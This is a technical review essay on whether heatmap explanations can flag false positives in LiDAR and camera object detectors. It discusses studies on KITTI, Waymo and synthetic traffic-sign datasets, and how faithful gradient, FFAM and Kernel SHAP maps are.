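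Plain gradients give a similar result on LiDAR data. Most of the shares by count that Gu and colleagues computed with them were below 0.5, for both true and false positives. The intuitive rule that most of the heat should be inside the box would therefore have rejected most of the true positives. But nearly all of the false positives had shares below 0.2, and the true positives tended to have higher shares, so the share can still help tell them apart if the threshold is chosen from data.

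### The experiment on KITTI and Waymo

Gu and colleagues trained three PointPillars models on 3,712 frames from KITTI and ran them on 3,769 other frames. Each model produced about 67,000 detections. For a second test, they used recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Because their time and computing power were limited, they trained only one model on a fifth of these recordings and examined 94,000 of its detections from 800 frames.

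They followed KITTI's rules for deciding which detections were true. These require an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *FFAM* (2024), which presents another heatmap method for LiDAR detectors. The limit for cars is strict enough that a standard car box placed 30 cm too far to one side, with an IoU of 0.68, counts as false. The results for false detections therefore combine ghosts and badly placed boxes.

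Gu and colleagues gave each detection eight heatmap scores, one for each combination of gradient method (plain gradients or Integrated Gradients), map (positive or negative) and measure (sum or count). They compared these scores with three numbers available without a heatmap: the distance of the box from the sensor, the number of laser points in the box, and the class score.

The table gives the AUROC for the last two and for the best heatmap score, which in every row was the share by count in the negative map from plain gradients. (On two Waymo rows the positive map tied with it.)

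| Data and reported class | Laser points in the box | Best heatmap score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all | 0.720 | 0.908 | 0.971 |
| KITTI, car | 0.779 | 0.869 | 0.964 |
| KITTI, pedestrian | 0.832 | 0.894 | 0.958 |
| KITTI, cyclist | 0.780 | 0.855 | 0.965 |
| Waymo, all | 0.701 | 0.793 | 0.965 |
| Waymo, vehicle | 0.809 | 0.860 | 0.982 |
| Waymo, pedestrian | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.927 |
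| Waymo, cyclist | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.979 |

The heatmap helps distinguish correct detections from false ones, but the class score does this better in every row and needs no extra computation, since the detector already outputs it. On KITTI, the heatmap ranked the false positive above the true positive in 9.2% of pairs, compared with 2.9% for the class score. On Waymo, the figures were 20.7% and 3.5%.

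The negative map, which marks features that would lower the class score if they increased, did best, but the positive map was nearly as good, with an AUROC of 0.903 against 0.908 on KITTI. The two maps are likely to highlight much the same places, because each cell has 64 channels, and a cell that matters to the detector probably has some that raise the score and some that lower it. Switching from counting cells to summing their heat made a bigger difference, reducing the negative map's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.822.

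The result is weakest for pedestrians on Waymo, where 0.651 is not far above guessing. This may be partly because the grid is coarse. Its cells were 33 cm wide on Waymo, so an enlarged standard pedestrian box covers an area of about 11 cells, compared with 47 on KITTI, and one or two cells at the edge can change the share considerably. The Waymo model also trained for fewer rounds, but its class score still reached 0.927.

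### The improvement of more than 100%

Gu and colleagues report that heatmap scores improve AUPR for finding true positives by more than 100% over simple rules such as guessing or counting laser points. For pedestrians on KITTI, the best heatmap score reached an AUPR of 0.572, compared with 0.250 for the number of laser points and 0.071 for guessing. The class score was higher, at 0.759.

For pedestrians on Waymo, the heatmap scored 0.340, also more than double the 0.147 for laser points. But on this measure, the laser-point rule did worse than guessing, which would score 0.176.

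When the task is to find false positives, however, the heatmap has little or no advantage over the number of laser points in the box. For pedestrians on KITTI, the number of points already gave an AUPR of 0.984, and the heatmap raised it to 0.990. On Waymo, the number of points reached 0.925, while the best heatmap score reached 0.889. Even distance from the sensor did better than that, at 0.897. A pedestrian box with only two laser points in it is probably wrong, and the count is enough to show this without a heatmap.

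The AUPR for true positives is more informative than these last figures, even though a monitor is meant to catch false positives. False positives were so common that the last figures mostly reflect how well a score picks out the obvious ones. The AUPR for true positives depends more on the top of the ranking, where false detections look most convincing and a monitor is most useful. On that measure, the heatmap did much better than the laser points but worse than the class score.

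### Why plain gradients beat Integrated Gradients

For pedestrians and cyclists, plain gradients separated true from false detections better than Integrated Gradients did, even though Integrated Gradients uses many gradient computations for each heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy formal requirements that plain gradients violate, and Gu and colleagues describe its maps as easier for people to understand than the blurry ones from plain gradients.

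The most likely cause is the last step of the formula, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. The baseline here is an empty pseudo-image, all zeros. A cell without laser points is also zero, so the difference is zero and the cell gets no heat, however large its gradient. Dark pixels in photographs have the same problem. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), which presents SmoothTaylor, a method meant to improve on Integrated Gradients, points out that inputs near zero never appear on a map with a zero baseline.

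On a grid that is 97% empty, leaving out the cells without laser points removes most of the map. In an invented example, a true pedestrian detection has 8 hot cells inside the box and 12 outside, and a false one has 4 inside and 36 outside. All the hot cells inside the boxes contain laser points, but only 3 of the 12 outside the true detection's box and 2 of the 36 outside the false one's do.

| Detection | Share by count, plain gradients | Share by count, Integrated Gradients |
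|---|---|---|
| True pedestrian | 8 of 20, or 0.40 | 8 of 11, or 0.73 |
| False pedestrian | 4 of 40, or 0.10 | 4 of 6, or 0.67 |

With plain gradients, a threshold of 0.25 easily separates the two detections. With Integrated Gradients, both look well supported, because the 34 hot but empty cells around the false pedestrian drop out of the heatmap. The measured shares followed this pattern, with both true and false positives spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 under Integrated Gradients.

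Empty cells can also be evidence. Seen from above, a car has laser points along its outline and is mostly empty in the middle, whereas a pedestrian is usually filled with points. A detector can use the empty middle to tell them apart, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline assigns no heat to empty cells.

To test the explanation, Gu and colleagues removed the multiplication and repeated the KITTI experiment. The table shows averages over the four scores from each method.

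| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Without the multiplication | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, car | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
| AUROC, pedestrian | 0.693 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| AUROC, cyclist | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| AUPR, pedestrian | 0.149 | 0.321 | 0.547 |
| AUPR, cyclist | 0.243 | 0.282 | 0.490 |

For pedestrians, the change closed about four fifths of the gap in AUROC but less than half of the gap in AUPR. For cyclists, it closed only a small part of either gap. So the multiplication explains a good deal of the difference, but not all of it. The rest may arise because Integrated Gradients averages over faint versions of the scene, which the detector never saw in training and may respond to strangely.

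For cars, by contrast, the original Integrated Gradients had the best average AUROC, and removing the multiplication lowered it. But the best single score for cars came from plain gradients, scored by count. Integrated Gradients therefore isn't worth its extra computation as a monitor signal on these data, although plain gradients don't always do better.

This also casts doubt on the check's premise that a low share reveals evidence in the wrong place. Plain gradients did well largely because they left heat on empty ground, and counting cells did better than adding up their heat. A false detection may have a more scattered gradient than a true one without depending on any particular object elsewhere in the scene. The share would then measure scatter, which can still help sort detections, but it would be wrong to tell an engineer that the detector had mistaken the awning for a pedestrian.

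### Detections a car would already have dropped

About 77% of the detections on KITTI and 72% of those on Waymo were false positives. On KITTI, each frame had on average nearly 14 false positives and about four true ones. A car could not drive on such output, so a deployed system would set a higher threshold for the class score. Many of these false positives were probably weak detections that the higher threshold would have removed before they reached a monitor. This is an inference from the proportions and from how well the class score separated true positives from false ones. Gu and colleagues do not raise the point or give results for high-scoring detections alone.

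The effect on the AUROC could be large. Imagine 100 detections, of which 23 are true and 77 false. Of the false ones, 63 are weak, and their heatmap shares are lower than those of all the true detections. The other 14 have high class scores, and their shares are indistinguishable from those of the true ones, so on them the heatmap is no better than guessing. The AUROC over all 100 is

$$\frac{63 \times 1 + 14 \times 0.5}{77} = 0.909$$

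This is almost exactly the 0.908 that Gu and colleagues measured. Once the class-score threshold removes the 63 weak detections, the AUROC falls to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and on KITTI the heatmap may work well on strong detections too. We can't tell from the published AUROC, but it would be easy to check by repeating the calculation only for detections with a class score above, say, 0.5.

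High-scoring false positives are common enough to matter. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) ran a recent camera detector, YOLOv9-E, on 3,772 images without any labelled objects and found a substantial number of them. A score threshold removes weak false positives but leaves these in place. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors LiDAR detectors through statistics of their internal activations, also describes confident errors as a known weakness of neural detectors. *FFAM* found that the average heatmaps of false positives resembled those of true positives, so the pessimistic version of the example is plausible.

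Label errors complicate such a test. *LMD* (Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) reviews false positives from LiDAR detectors on nuScenes, another public driving dataset. Of the 100 false positives that its quality estimate rated highest, 43 were due to label errors, such as real objects the annotators had missed, compared with only three of 100 chosen at random. Label errors therefore hardly affect an average over all detections, but they can make a good monitor look worse on the detections it gives the highest confidence.

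### Adding the heatmap to the class score

A heatmap score that is worse than the class score at identifying true detections could still help when the two are combined. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained a very small neural network to tell true detections from false ones, using the class score and the four heatmap scores from plain gradients. They trained it separately for each reported class, and separately for boxes with fewer than 100 laser points and boxes with more. The table shows the AUPR for finding true positives on KITTI.

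| Reported class | Under 100 points: class score alone | Under 100 points: with heatmap | 100 points or more: class score alone | 100 points or more: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pedestrian | 0.492 | 0.540 | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Cyclist | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.946 |

The only sizeable gain was for pedestrians with few laser points, from 0.492 to 0.540. Roughly 49% of the detections a system kept would be real pedestrians with the class score alone, and 54% with the heatmap added, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. The AUROC for the same group rose from 0.932 to 0.944. The heatmap made little or no difference for cars and cyclists.

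This result is more relevant than the AUROC of 0.908. The heatmap may contain information that the class score lacks, and this information helps where the detector is weakest. A pedestrian who returns few laser points is often far away or partly hidden, so a little extra evidence could be useful.

However, the test data may have included near-copies of the training data. Gu and colleagues shuffled the detections, duplicated them four times, and only then split the data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. They do not say how they assigned the copies to the parts. If they did so at random and there were four copies of each detection, the chance that all four landed in the same part was (1/5)³, or 0.8%. Nearly every detection in the test part would then have had a copy in the training data, differing only by a small amount of random noise. This is an inference from their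 procedure, and they do not discuss the possibility.

Copies on both sides of a split can make a model look better than it is, because it can memorise answers instead of learning a rule. The effect is probably limited here, since the network had only about 20 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise thousands of detections. But the gain is also modest, and the class score on its own had no training that could have benefited from the copies. A cleaner test would assign each drive entirely to training or to testing, so that the same pedestrian could not appear in both.

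### A cheaper way to improve the class score

Riedlinger and colleagues ran a cleaner test of this kind on PointPillars, but without heatmaps. Their software computes 90 numbers for each detection, describing, among other things, the size and position of the box, the laser points inside it, and the overlapping candidate boxes that the detector discarded. A small model uses these numbers to estimate whether the detection is true. The researchers trained and tested this model on separate frames and ignored detections with class scores below 0.1.

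On KITTI, the AUROC rose from 0.953 with the class score alone to 0.959 with all the features, and on nuScenes it rose from 0.813 to 0.928. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, partly because Riedlinger and colleagues accepted an IoU of 0.5 for every class. Still, the class score seems to leave little room for improvement on KITTI, so nuScenes would be a better dataset for testing what a heatmap can add.

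A fair test of a heatmap therefore checks whether it improves on the class score and these easily computed features together. Gu and colleagues had the number of laser points and the distance, but gave the small network neither. Splitting the detections at 100 points accounts for some of this information, but boxes with 5 and 95 points still went into the same group. Part of the gain for pedestrians with few points might therefore have come from the number of laser points alone.

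No independent replication seems to have appeared. In a Waterloo thesis of the same title, Gu also used the share to train a 3D detector, adding a penalty based on where the detector's heat fell to the usual penalty for errors. Gu found that this could improve performance, but only if the penalty was applied to the right detections. A detector trained this way might also concentrate its heat inside the boxes of its false detections, which would make the share less useful for finding them.

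## False detections whose heatmaps look normal

A false detection can have a normal heatmap even if nobody has trained the detector to keep its heat inside the box. The clearest evidence of this on driving data comes from *FFAM*, which averaged the heatmaps of a LiDAR detector's true positives and, separately, those of its false positives, and found that the two averages looked alike. If the individual heatmaps are alike too, a monitor that compares each new heatmap with a reference map will miss many false detections.

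### From feature values to a heatmap on laser points

FFAM stands for "feature factorization activation map". On the KITTI recordings, the researchers applied it to SECOND, a detector that divides the space around the car into small blocks called voxels. SECOND computes a list of feature values for each voxel that contains laser points. FFAM then takes three steps:

1. Factorise the feature values. The software approximates the table of feature values by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One table describes 64 recurring patterns, which often correspond to parts such as wheels or a car roof. The other records how strongly each voxel shows each pattern. Adding up a voxel's 64 strengths gives a high number where many patterns come together.
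2. Weight the result for one detection. The map from the first step is the same for every detection in the scene. The software therefore takes the numbers that describe the chosen detection (position, size and class score) and uses backpropagation to find how sensitive they are to each voxel's features. It multiplies this sensitivity by the number from the first step.
3. Transfer the heat to the laser points. The voxels are coarse at this stage, so each point gets a weighted average of up to 16 nearby voxels, with the closest counting most.

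Before the third step, the heat of voxel $i$ is

$$M_i = \hat V_i\,\hat\omega_i, \qquad V_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} H_{ij}, \qquad \omega_i = \sum_k |G_{ik}|$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $j$ in the voxel, $G_{ik}$ is the gradient for feature $k$, and the hats mark normalised values. Suppose a voxel on the chosen pedestrian's shoulder has 0.9 for patterns and 0.8 for sensitivity. Its heat is 0.72. A voxel on another pedestrian's shoulder also has 0.9 for patterns but only 0.05 for sensitivity, so its heat is 0.045.

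To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the hottest laser points first and measured how well the detector's box still overlapped the real object. FFAM scored 0.071 (lower is better), compared with 0.134 for ODAM and 0.335 for Grad-CAM. The hottest point lay inside the labelled box for 99.1% of objects, and 66% of the heat was inside the box.

However, they tested only objects that the detector had found correctly, so we cannot tell from these scores whether the heatmap of a ghost is faithful. They also removed only points within two box diagonals of the object's centre, which is about 4 m for a pedestrian. The test therefore could not have shown that a detection depended on an awning 10 m away.

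The factorisation also moves heat into the box without making the map much more faithful. Adding it raised the share of heat inside the box from 0.563 to 0.664, but the removal score improved only from 0.076 to 0.071. The score on the reverse test, which adds points to an empty scene, hardly changed. The researchers think this is because the detector partly relies on an object's surroundings, which the more compact map leaves out. The compact map is clearer, but a monitor needs the heat outside the box to detect that something is wrong.

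### The averages for true and false positives

To average the heatmaps, the software scaled all the boxes to the same size, turned them to face the same way and lined up their centres. It then divided the space into small blocks and averaged the heat of the laser points in each. For SECOND, the heat was mostly on the four corners of cars, the head and shoulders of pedestrians, and the head and back of cyclists.

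The heatmaps for false positives had patterns similar to those for correct detections. The researchers concluded that the detector reports a false object because it has found a pattern like that of a real one. They judged the similarity by comparing pictures and did not give a numerical measure of it.

False positives did differ from true positives in their laser points, with about a third of the point density and more noise points around them. The researchers believe that noise and sparse points may help cause false positives. That is plausible, but distance could also explain part of the difference, since faraway objects return fewer points and are harder to recognise.

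The ratio of cars to pedestrians to cyclists was about 36:5:2 among true positives and 13:8:2 among false positives. Relative to true positives, false positives were about 4.4 times as common for pedestrians as for cars. This is unfortunate for the check, because pedestrians are also the class for which a heatmap seemed most likely to add information beyond the class score.

It is unclear how many of these false positives were ghosts. The study followed KITTI's rules, so its false positives also include badly placed boxes on real pedestrians, and the heatmaps for those boxes should look normal. Vans and trams cause a similar problem. Lang and colleagues name them as common sources of false positives for PointPillars, and a van has corners much like a car's. If most of the false positives were of these kinds, we could learn little about ghosts from the similar averages.

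### Why a ghost can pass the check

Some ghosts can also be expected to have normal heatmaps, whatever the averages show, because the heatmap comes from the same network as the detection. Suppose the detector mistakes a roadside bush for a pedestrian because the bush has a narrow top and a broad middle. The laser points on the bush produce the features of a head and shoulders, the detector draws a box around them, and the heatmap marks the same points. The share inside the box is high and the distance to the reference map is small, so the monitor accepts the detection.

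The heatmap correctly shows that the detection depended on the contents of the box. The check tests whether the box and the evidence agree, which they do here, but it cannot establish that the object exists. A more faithful heatmap would only make the monitor more likely to accept the bush as the detected object.

Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, found an early version of this problem in camera detectors that described an image mainly by the directions of its edges. One detector gave a high score to a car it reported in a patch of sea water. When the researchers turned the edge description back into a picture, it looked like a car. Other high-scoring false alarms also looked like the reported object when reconstructed this way, though they were obviously wrong in the original photographs. The researchers therefore doubted that more data or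 a better learning algorithm would correct such errors. Modern detectors learn their own features, so that conclusion may no longer hold, but a heatmap still depends on whatever features the detector uses.

Sometimes the misleading shape is already in the sensor data. Glass can reflect laser pulses so that the LiDAR records a person where nobody is standing. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) tested this with PV-RCNN, another LiDAR detector trained on KITTI, which reported pedestrians for 67.9% of such reflections, including one behind a glass wall. The study did not compute heatmaps, but the points lie inside the box and have roughly the shape of a person, so both versions of the check would probably accept many of these detections.

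Removing the ghost points before detection reduced the rate to 1.34%. The removal method used the full waveform, a record of how the returning light rises and falls over time that ordinary point clouds leave out. Unlike the detector's own heatmap, extra information of this kind or an independent checker can help test whether the pedestrian exists.

### Where the evidence lay in known errors

*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) used masking to investigate individual detections by PointPillars. The method resembles D-RISE, but it removes the laser points in randomly chosen 20 cm cubes instead of hiding parts of an image. The detector runs 3,000 times, and each laser point's score is the average similarity between the original detection and what the detector finds in the runs that kept that point. One scene takes about 50 seconds.

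More recent camera studies give further examples. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) looked at objects that a transformer detector had located almost perfectly but labelled wrongly. *On Thin Ice* (2025) examined a harbour seal detector. The last column of the table is inferred from where the heat lay.

| Study | Error | Where the heat lay | Likely result for share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
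| Schinagl and colleagues | Dumpster reported as a car | Top rear edge, which resembled a roof railing | Accepted |
| Schinagl and colleagues | Trailer reported as a car | Licence plate | Accepted |
| Xiang and colleagues | Person labelled as a bed | Person, but also quilt, pillow and wooden board | Possibly flagged |
| Xiang and colleagues | Chair labelled as a couch | Included the central cushion | Accepted |
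| Xiang and colleagues | Cup labelled as a bowl | Body of the cup, with little on the handle | Accepted |
| *On Thin Ice* | Black ice reported as a seal | The ice | Accepted |

A reference map might catch the cup, since the heat in a typical bowl could be arranged differently. It would be less likely to catch the trailer, because a licence plate is also normal evidence for a car. But researchers picked these examples to illustrate their methods, so we can't infer from them how common each kind of error is.

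Other errors depend more on the surroundings. In *Det-LIME*, heatmaps of false penguin detections highlighted albatrosses, the edge of the picture, and borders between rock and grass. A heatmap that highlighted an albatross inside the box would look normal, but one that highlighted a border extending past the box might not.

PointPillars produced some detections whose boxes contained no laser points. Schinagl and colleagues traced them to distinctive gaps in the laser points on the ground. The share of the heatmap inside each box would be zero, so a monitor would flag these detections, but counting the points in the box would do the same without a heatmap. Some of the objects may also have been real, because a very dark car can return too little light for the sensor to record and still leave a gap on the ground behind it.

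Correct detections use the surroundings too. When Schinagl and colleagues removed every laser point inside the detected boxes, the detector's confidence and the overlap with its original boxes fell sharply but did not reach zero.

The share of heat inside the box varies widely between heatmap methods, and OccAM's maps are an extreme case. *FFAM* measured a share of only 2.3% for them on KITTI, even though the hottest point was inside the box for about 95% of objects. This is probably because a point with no influence gets the average similarity instead of zero. For example, if a scene has 20,000 such points with heat of 0.2 each, and a car has 300 points with heat of 0.3 each, the car's share is only 90 out of 4,090, or 2.2%, even though all its points are hotter. Subtracting the average from every point before calculating the share would largely solve this.

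### How the share can still separate true from false

Gu and colleagues could separate true from false positives by the share inside the box, which is compatible with the averages looking alike.

Averaging can hide heat outside the box. Suppose one false positive in 100 depended on an awning ten metres to the left, and the laser points in that place were cold in the other 99. The average there would be only a hundredth of the awning's heat. If each of the others also depended on something in a different place, all of that heat would fade in the average, leaving only the common pattern inside the box. Individual maps can vary widely. In *On Thin Ice*, the share of the stronger heat inside the labelled boxes was 59%, plus or minus 31 percentage points.

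The averages also hide the difference in point density, because they show the heat per laser point, not the number of points. Suppose a true detection has 30 hot points inside its box and 10 outside, so its share by count is 0.75. A false detection with the same pattern but a third of the density inside its box has 10 hot points inside and, if the surroundings are unchanged, 10 outside, so its share is 0.50. The shares differ only because the number of points differs. This could be a large part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the best heatmap score did better than the number of points alone in Gu and colleagues' test.

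The heatmaps also differ. Gu and colleagues got their best results from plain gradients in PointPillars, which can leave heat on empty ground. FFAM gives heat only to laser points, and its factorisation concentrates it further. Scattered heat around a false detection could therefore appear in one kind of map but not the other.

### An experiment that could settle it

The best test would compute both kinds of heatmap for the same detections. SECOND would be a suitable detector, because FFAM needs 3D feature maps, which PointPillars does not have. The experiment could go as follows:

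1. Run SECOND on recordings that it was not trained on, and keep only detections with class scores high enough for a car to act on.
2. Have people inspect the false positives, correct any label errors, and sort the rest into badly placed boxes, wrong labels and ghosts. Among the ghosts, they should separate lookalikes such as bushes from reflections and empty boxes.
3. Compute a plain-gradient map and an FFAM map for every detection, and measure the share inside the box for each.
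4. Compare each ghost with true positives that have the same reported class and a similar class score, distance and number of laser points.

If the AUROC for ghosts stayed well above 0.5 in this comparison, the heatmap would contain information that the simpler numbers lack. If it fell to about 0.5, the share would mostly have been an indirect measure of the class score or the number of laser points. The result could also differ by type of ghost, with the check catching those that depend on their surroundings but missing the bushes.

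For ghosts with a low share, the researchers should also remove the hottest points outside the box and run the detector again. If these ghosts disappear more often than when the same number of random points outside the box are removed, the detections depended on something outside the box. Both groups have published their code, so most of the work would be sorting the false positives by hand.

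## Is looking at the background a fault? A controlled test with traffic signs

A removal test that shows a ghost depended on its surroundings justifies an alarm only if correct detections rarely depend on theirs. The check assumes that a sound detection relies mainly on the object itself, and researchers who use heatmaps to judge networks often assume the same. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a good explanation should mostly highlight the object, so more heat on the object is better.

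Several of the same researchers, at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, later tested this premise. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of traffic signs whose backgrounds either did or did not give a clue to which sign was shown, and measured how much of the heatmap's heat fell on the sign.

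### Six datasets of artificial signs

Real photographs are poorly suited to this question. Signs that warn of deer usually stand near woods, and it is debatable whether using the woods as a clue is useful or a fault in the network. It is hard to photograph the same signs in places where they don't normally stand for comparison, so the researchers rendered them on a computer.

They chose 82 kinds of German sign: 25 round, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and seven of other shapes. The backgrounds were 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. In the "correlated" datasets, each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely, so a wildlife warning appears in the countryside and a warning about children appears in town. In the "uncorrelated" datasets, the software picks any of the 140 scenes at random. Both versions have three levels of camera variation, in which the camera either faces the sign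 directly or turns away by random angles with a sideways standard deviation of 13.3° or 26.6°. Each of the six resulting datasets has 500 training images and 600 test images per sign.

The images are fairly realistic. In the earlier dataset paper, Sielemann and colleagues trained a network only on signs from the same rendering software. It correctly classified 98.2% of the real signs in GTSRB, the benchmark Hacker and Seewig also used for their sign monitor. A network trained on real signs reached 99.9%.

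The background experiment used three networks: ConvNeXt-Small, its smaller sibling ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the older ResNet50.

### Dividing the credit between sign and background

The researchers computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, a masking method based on an idea from game theory for dividing a reward among players. Here the players are parts of the image and the reward is the class score. Suppose there are only two parts, the sign and the background, and $v$ is the class score when the network receives only the parts named in brackets. The credit for the sign is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds once the background is there:

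$$\phi_{\text{sign}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{sign}) - v(\text{nothing})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{background})\big]$$

If the score is 0 with nothing visible, 0.9 with the sign alone, 0.2 with the background alone and 1.0 with both, the sign gets a credit of 0.85 and the background gets 0.15. The two credits add up to the full score.

In the experiment, the parts were 49 squares in a 7 by 7 grid. The squares have too many combinations to try them all, so the software tried 1,000 per image and estimated the credits from those.

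The share of heat on the sign, which the researchers call the pixel ratio, is calculated like the share inside the box but uses the sign's exact outline, so the upper corners of a triangular sign's box count as background. The ratio is the positive heat on the sign divided by a total, which the researchers describe once as all positive heat and once as the absolute value of all heat. With positive heat of 6 on the sign and 2 elsewhere, and negative heat of −2, the ratio is 0.75 by the first definition and 0.60 by the second. They probably used the first, since their worked example and the earlier paper both use only positive heat.

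### More heat on the background, slightly fewer errors

The table shows the average share of heat on the sign. Sielemann and colleagues measured each average on the same 16,400 test images, which show signs from the front in their usual surroundings.

| Network | Camera variation in training | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated | Grad-CAM, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
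| ConvNeXt-Small | none | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | none | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet50 | none | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
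| ResNet50 | medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet50 | high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

Training with correlated backgrounds lowered the share in 15 of the 18 comparisons. With Kernel SHAP the drop was never more than 0.026. The researchers consider the trend significant because the margins of error are small, at most 0.0035 for Kernel SHAP. But those margins only cover the choice of test images. Each average apparently comes from a single training run, and training the same network again might also shift the share a little. So the consistent direction is better evidence of an effect than the small margins are.

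Networks trained with correlated backgrounds were also slightly more accurate on signs in their usual surroundings. With ConvNeXt-Small and no camera variation, accuracy at the end of training was 99.89%, against 99.88% for the network trained with uncorrelated backgrounds, or about 54 errors instead of 59 in 49,200 images. The difference is tiny, but correlated backgrounds gave the higher accuracy for all three networks and all three levels of camera variation. A statistical test on 54 pairs of results gave a p-value of 0.0001. The p-value somewhat overstates the certainty, because each training run supplied two results, measured at different points in training.

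On random backgrounds the order was reversed. The ConvNeXt-Small network trained with correlated backgrounds made about 98 errors, and the other made about 84. Across all the comparisons, training with correlated backgrounds gained about 0.02 percentage points in the usual surroundings and lost about 0.04 in random ones. So the background was a real clue, but relying on it helped slightly only when the surroundings stayed as they were in training.

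ResNet50 had the highest share on the sign in every row of the table, but it was the least accurate of the three networks throughout. A low share therefore did not indicate a poor network here.

The background can also matter for a reason unrelated to whether it shows town or country. When the researchers trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share on the sign rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.027 to 0.080. With Kernel SHAP, this was a larger change than the correlated backgrounds produced. For ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs, the share rose from 0.58 to 0.66. This is probably because the outline helps to tell signs apart only when their shapes differ, and a network can find the outline only by comparing the sign with what lies just beyond it. However, the single-shape networks had only 25 kinds of sign to tell apart instead of 82, which may explain part of the rise. The researchers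 had expected camera variation to matter too, but found no clear pattern.

The experiment tested only the classification of cropped pictures, each showing one sign. No detector had to find the signs, so there could be no ghost detections. The networks were right more than 99% of the time. At 99.88% accuracy, the 16,400 images behind each average would include only about 20 errors, so the averages almost entirely reflect correct answers. The researchers did not compare the share for right and wrong answers. Their experiment is good evidence against treating heat on the background as a fault in itself, but it does not show how often a low share accompanies an error. Gu and colleagues' LiDAR test is better evidence on that.

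### Why a threshold does not carry over

Suppose engineers build a monitor that uses Grad-CAM with ResNet50 and raises an alarm when less than 70% of the heat is on the sign. Most correctly recognized signs should pass, because the average share in the same table is about 92%. If the engineers then replace ResNet50 with ConvNeXt-Small, the average falls to 55%, and the monitor would flag the typical correctly recognized sign even though the new network is more accurate.

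The share also changes with the heatmap method, as the comparison of G-CAME with D-RISE showed. Engineers cannot correct for this with a conversion factor, because the direction of the change depends on the network. In the rows without camera variation, switching from Kernel SHAP to Grad-CAM raises the share for ResNet50 from 0.742 to 0.919 but lowers it for ConvNeXt-Small from 0.659 to 0.547. The ranking of the networks changes too. The Grad-CAM results support the conclusion by Sielemann and colleagues that larger networks put more heat on the background, but with Kernel SHAP, ConvNeXt-Small had a slightly higher share on the sign than the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny in all six cases.

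The threshold may not even survive retraining. For ConvNeXt-Tiny with frontal images, changing only the backgrounds in the training data moved the Grad-CAM share from 0.815 to 0.687. Other things that shift the share include:

- The shape of the sign. For ConvNeXt-Small, trained on frontal signs with uncorrelated backgrounds, the Kernel SHAP share was 0.74 for rectangular signs, 0.67 for round ones and 0.62 for triangular ones.
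- The resolution of the heatmap. Finer grids gave lower shares, though the order of the shapes stayed the same.
- Motion blur. In the earlier paper, Sielemann and colleagues measured a share of 0.74 on sharp images, 0.63 with medium blur and 0.58 with strong blur, using the smaller network ResNet-18.

With a threshold of 0.65, ResNet-18 would pass on the typical sharp image and fail on the typical blurred one. Some caution about blurred images is sensible because the network also classified them less reliably, but a monitor can measure blur directly, without a heatmap.

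Engineers can partly solve this by setting a separate threshold for each network, heatmap method and class, for example at the value that 95% of correct detections exceed. They would have to set the thresholds again after every retraining. These thresholds would keep false alarms at a known rate, but only on familiar data.

### When the surroundings help

Traffic signs are legible on their own, so the background adds little. Pedestrians are often harder to recognize without it, because a person far down the road may be a dark vertical smudge a few pixels wide. The smudge is probably a pedestrian if it stands on a pavement and is about as tall as a person would be at that distance, but it is probably a chimney if it rises from a roof. A detector has to use pixels outside the bounding box to tell the two apart.

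*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) supports this for pedestrian detectors. It concludes that finding small pedestrians requires all the available pixels, inside and around the detection window. It also found that false detections on the background were mostly vertical structures, and suggests giving detectors a taller view of the scene and a rough estimate of height. More context could therefore prevent some false detections, while also lowering the share of the heatmap inside the box for real pedestrians.

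Context helped older detectors moderately. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) compared methods with and without context and found that it reduced the proportion of missed pedestrians by about 3 to 7 percentage points, while most of the detectors' quality came from other factors.

Context also helps when something hides part of a person. In *Feature Calibration Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that pedestrians are often on the sidewalk but seldom in the air, and they designed their detector to use the region around each candidate box. A heatmap check with a strict threshold would be most likely to reject detections of these partly hidden people, who are especially dangerous for a car to miss.

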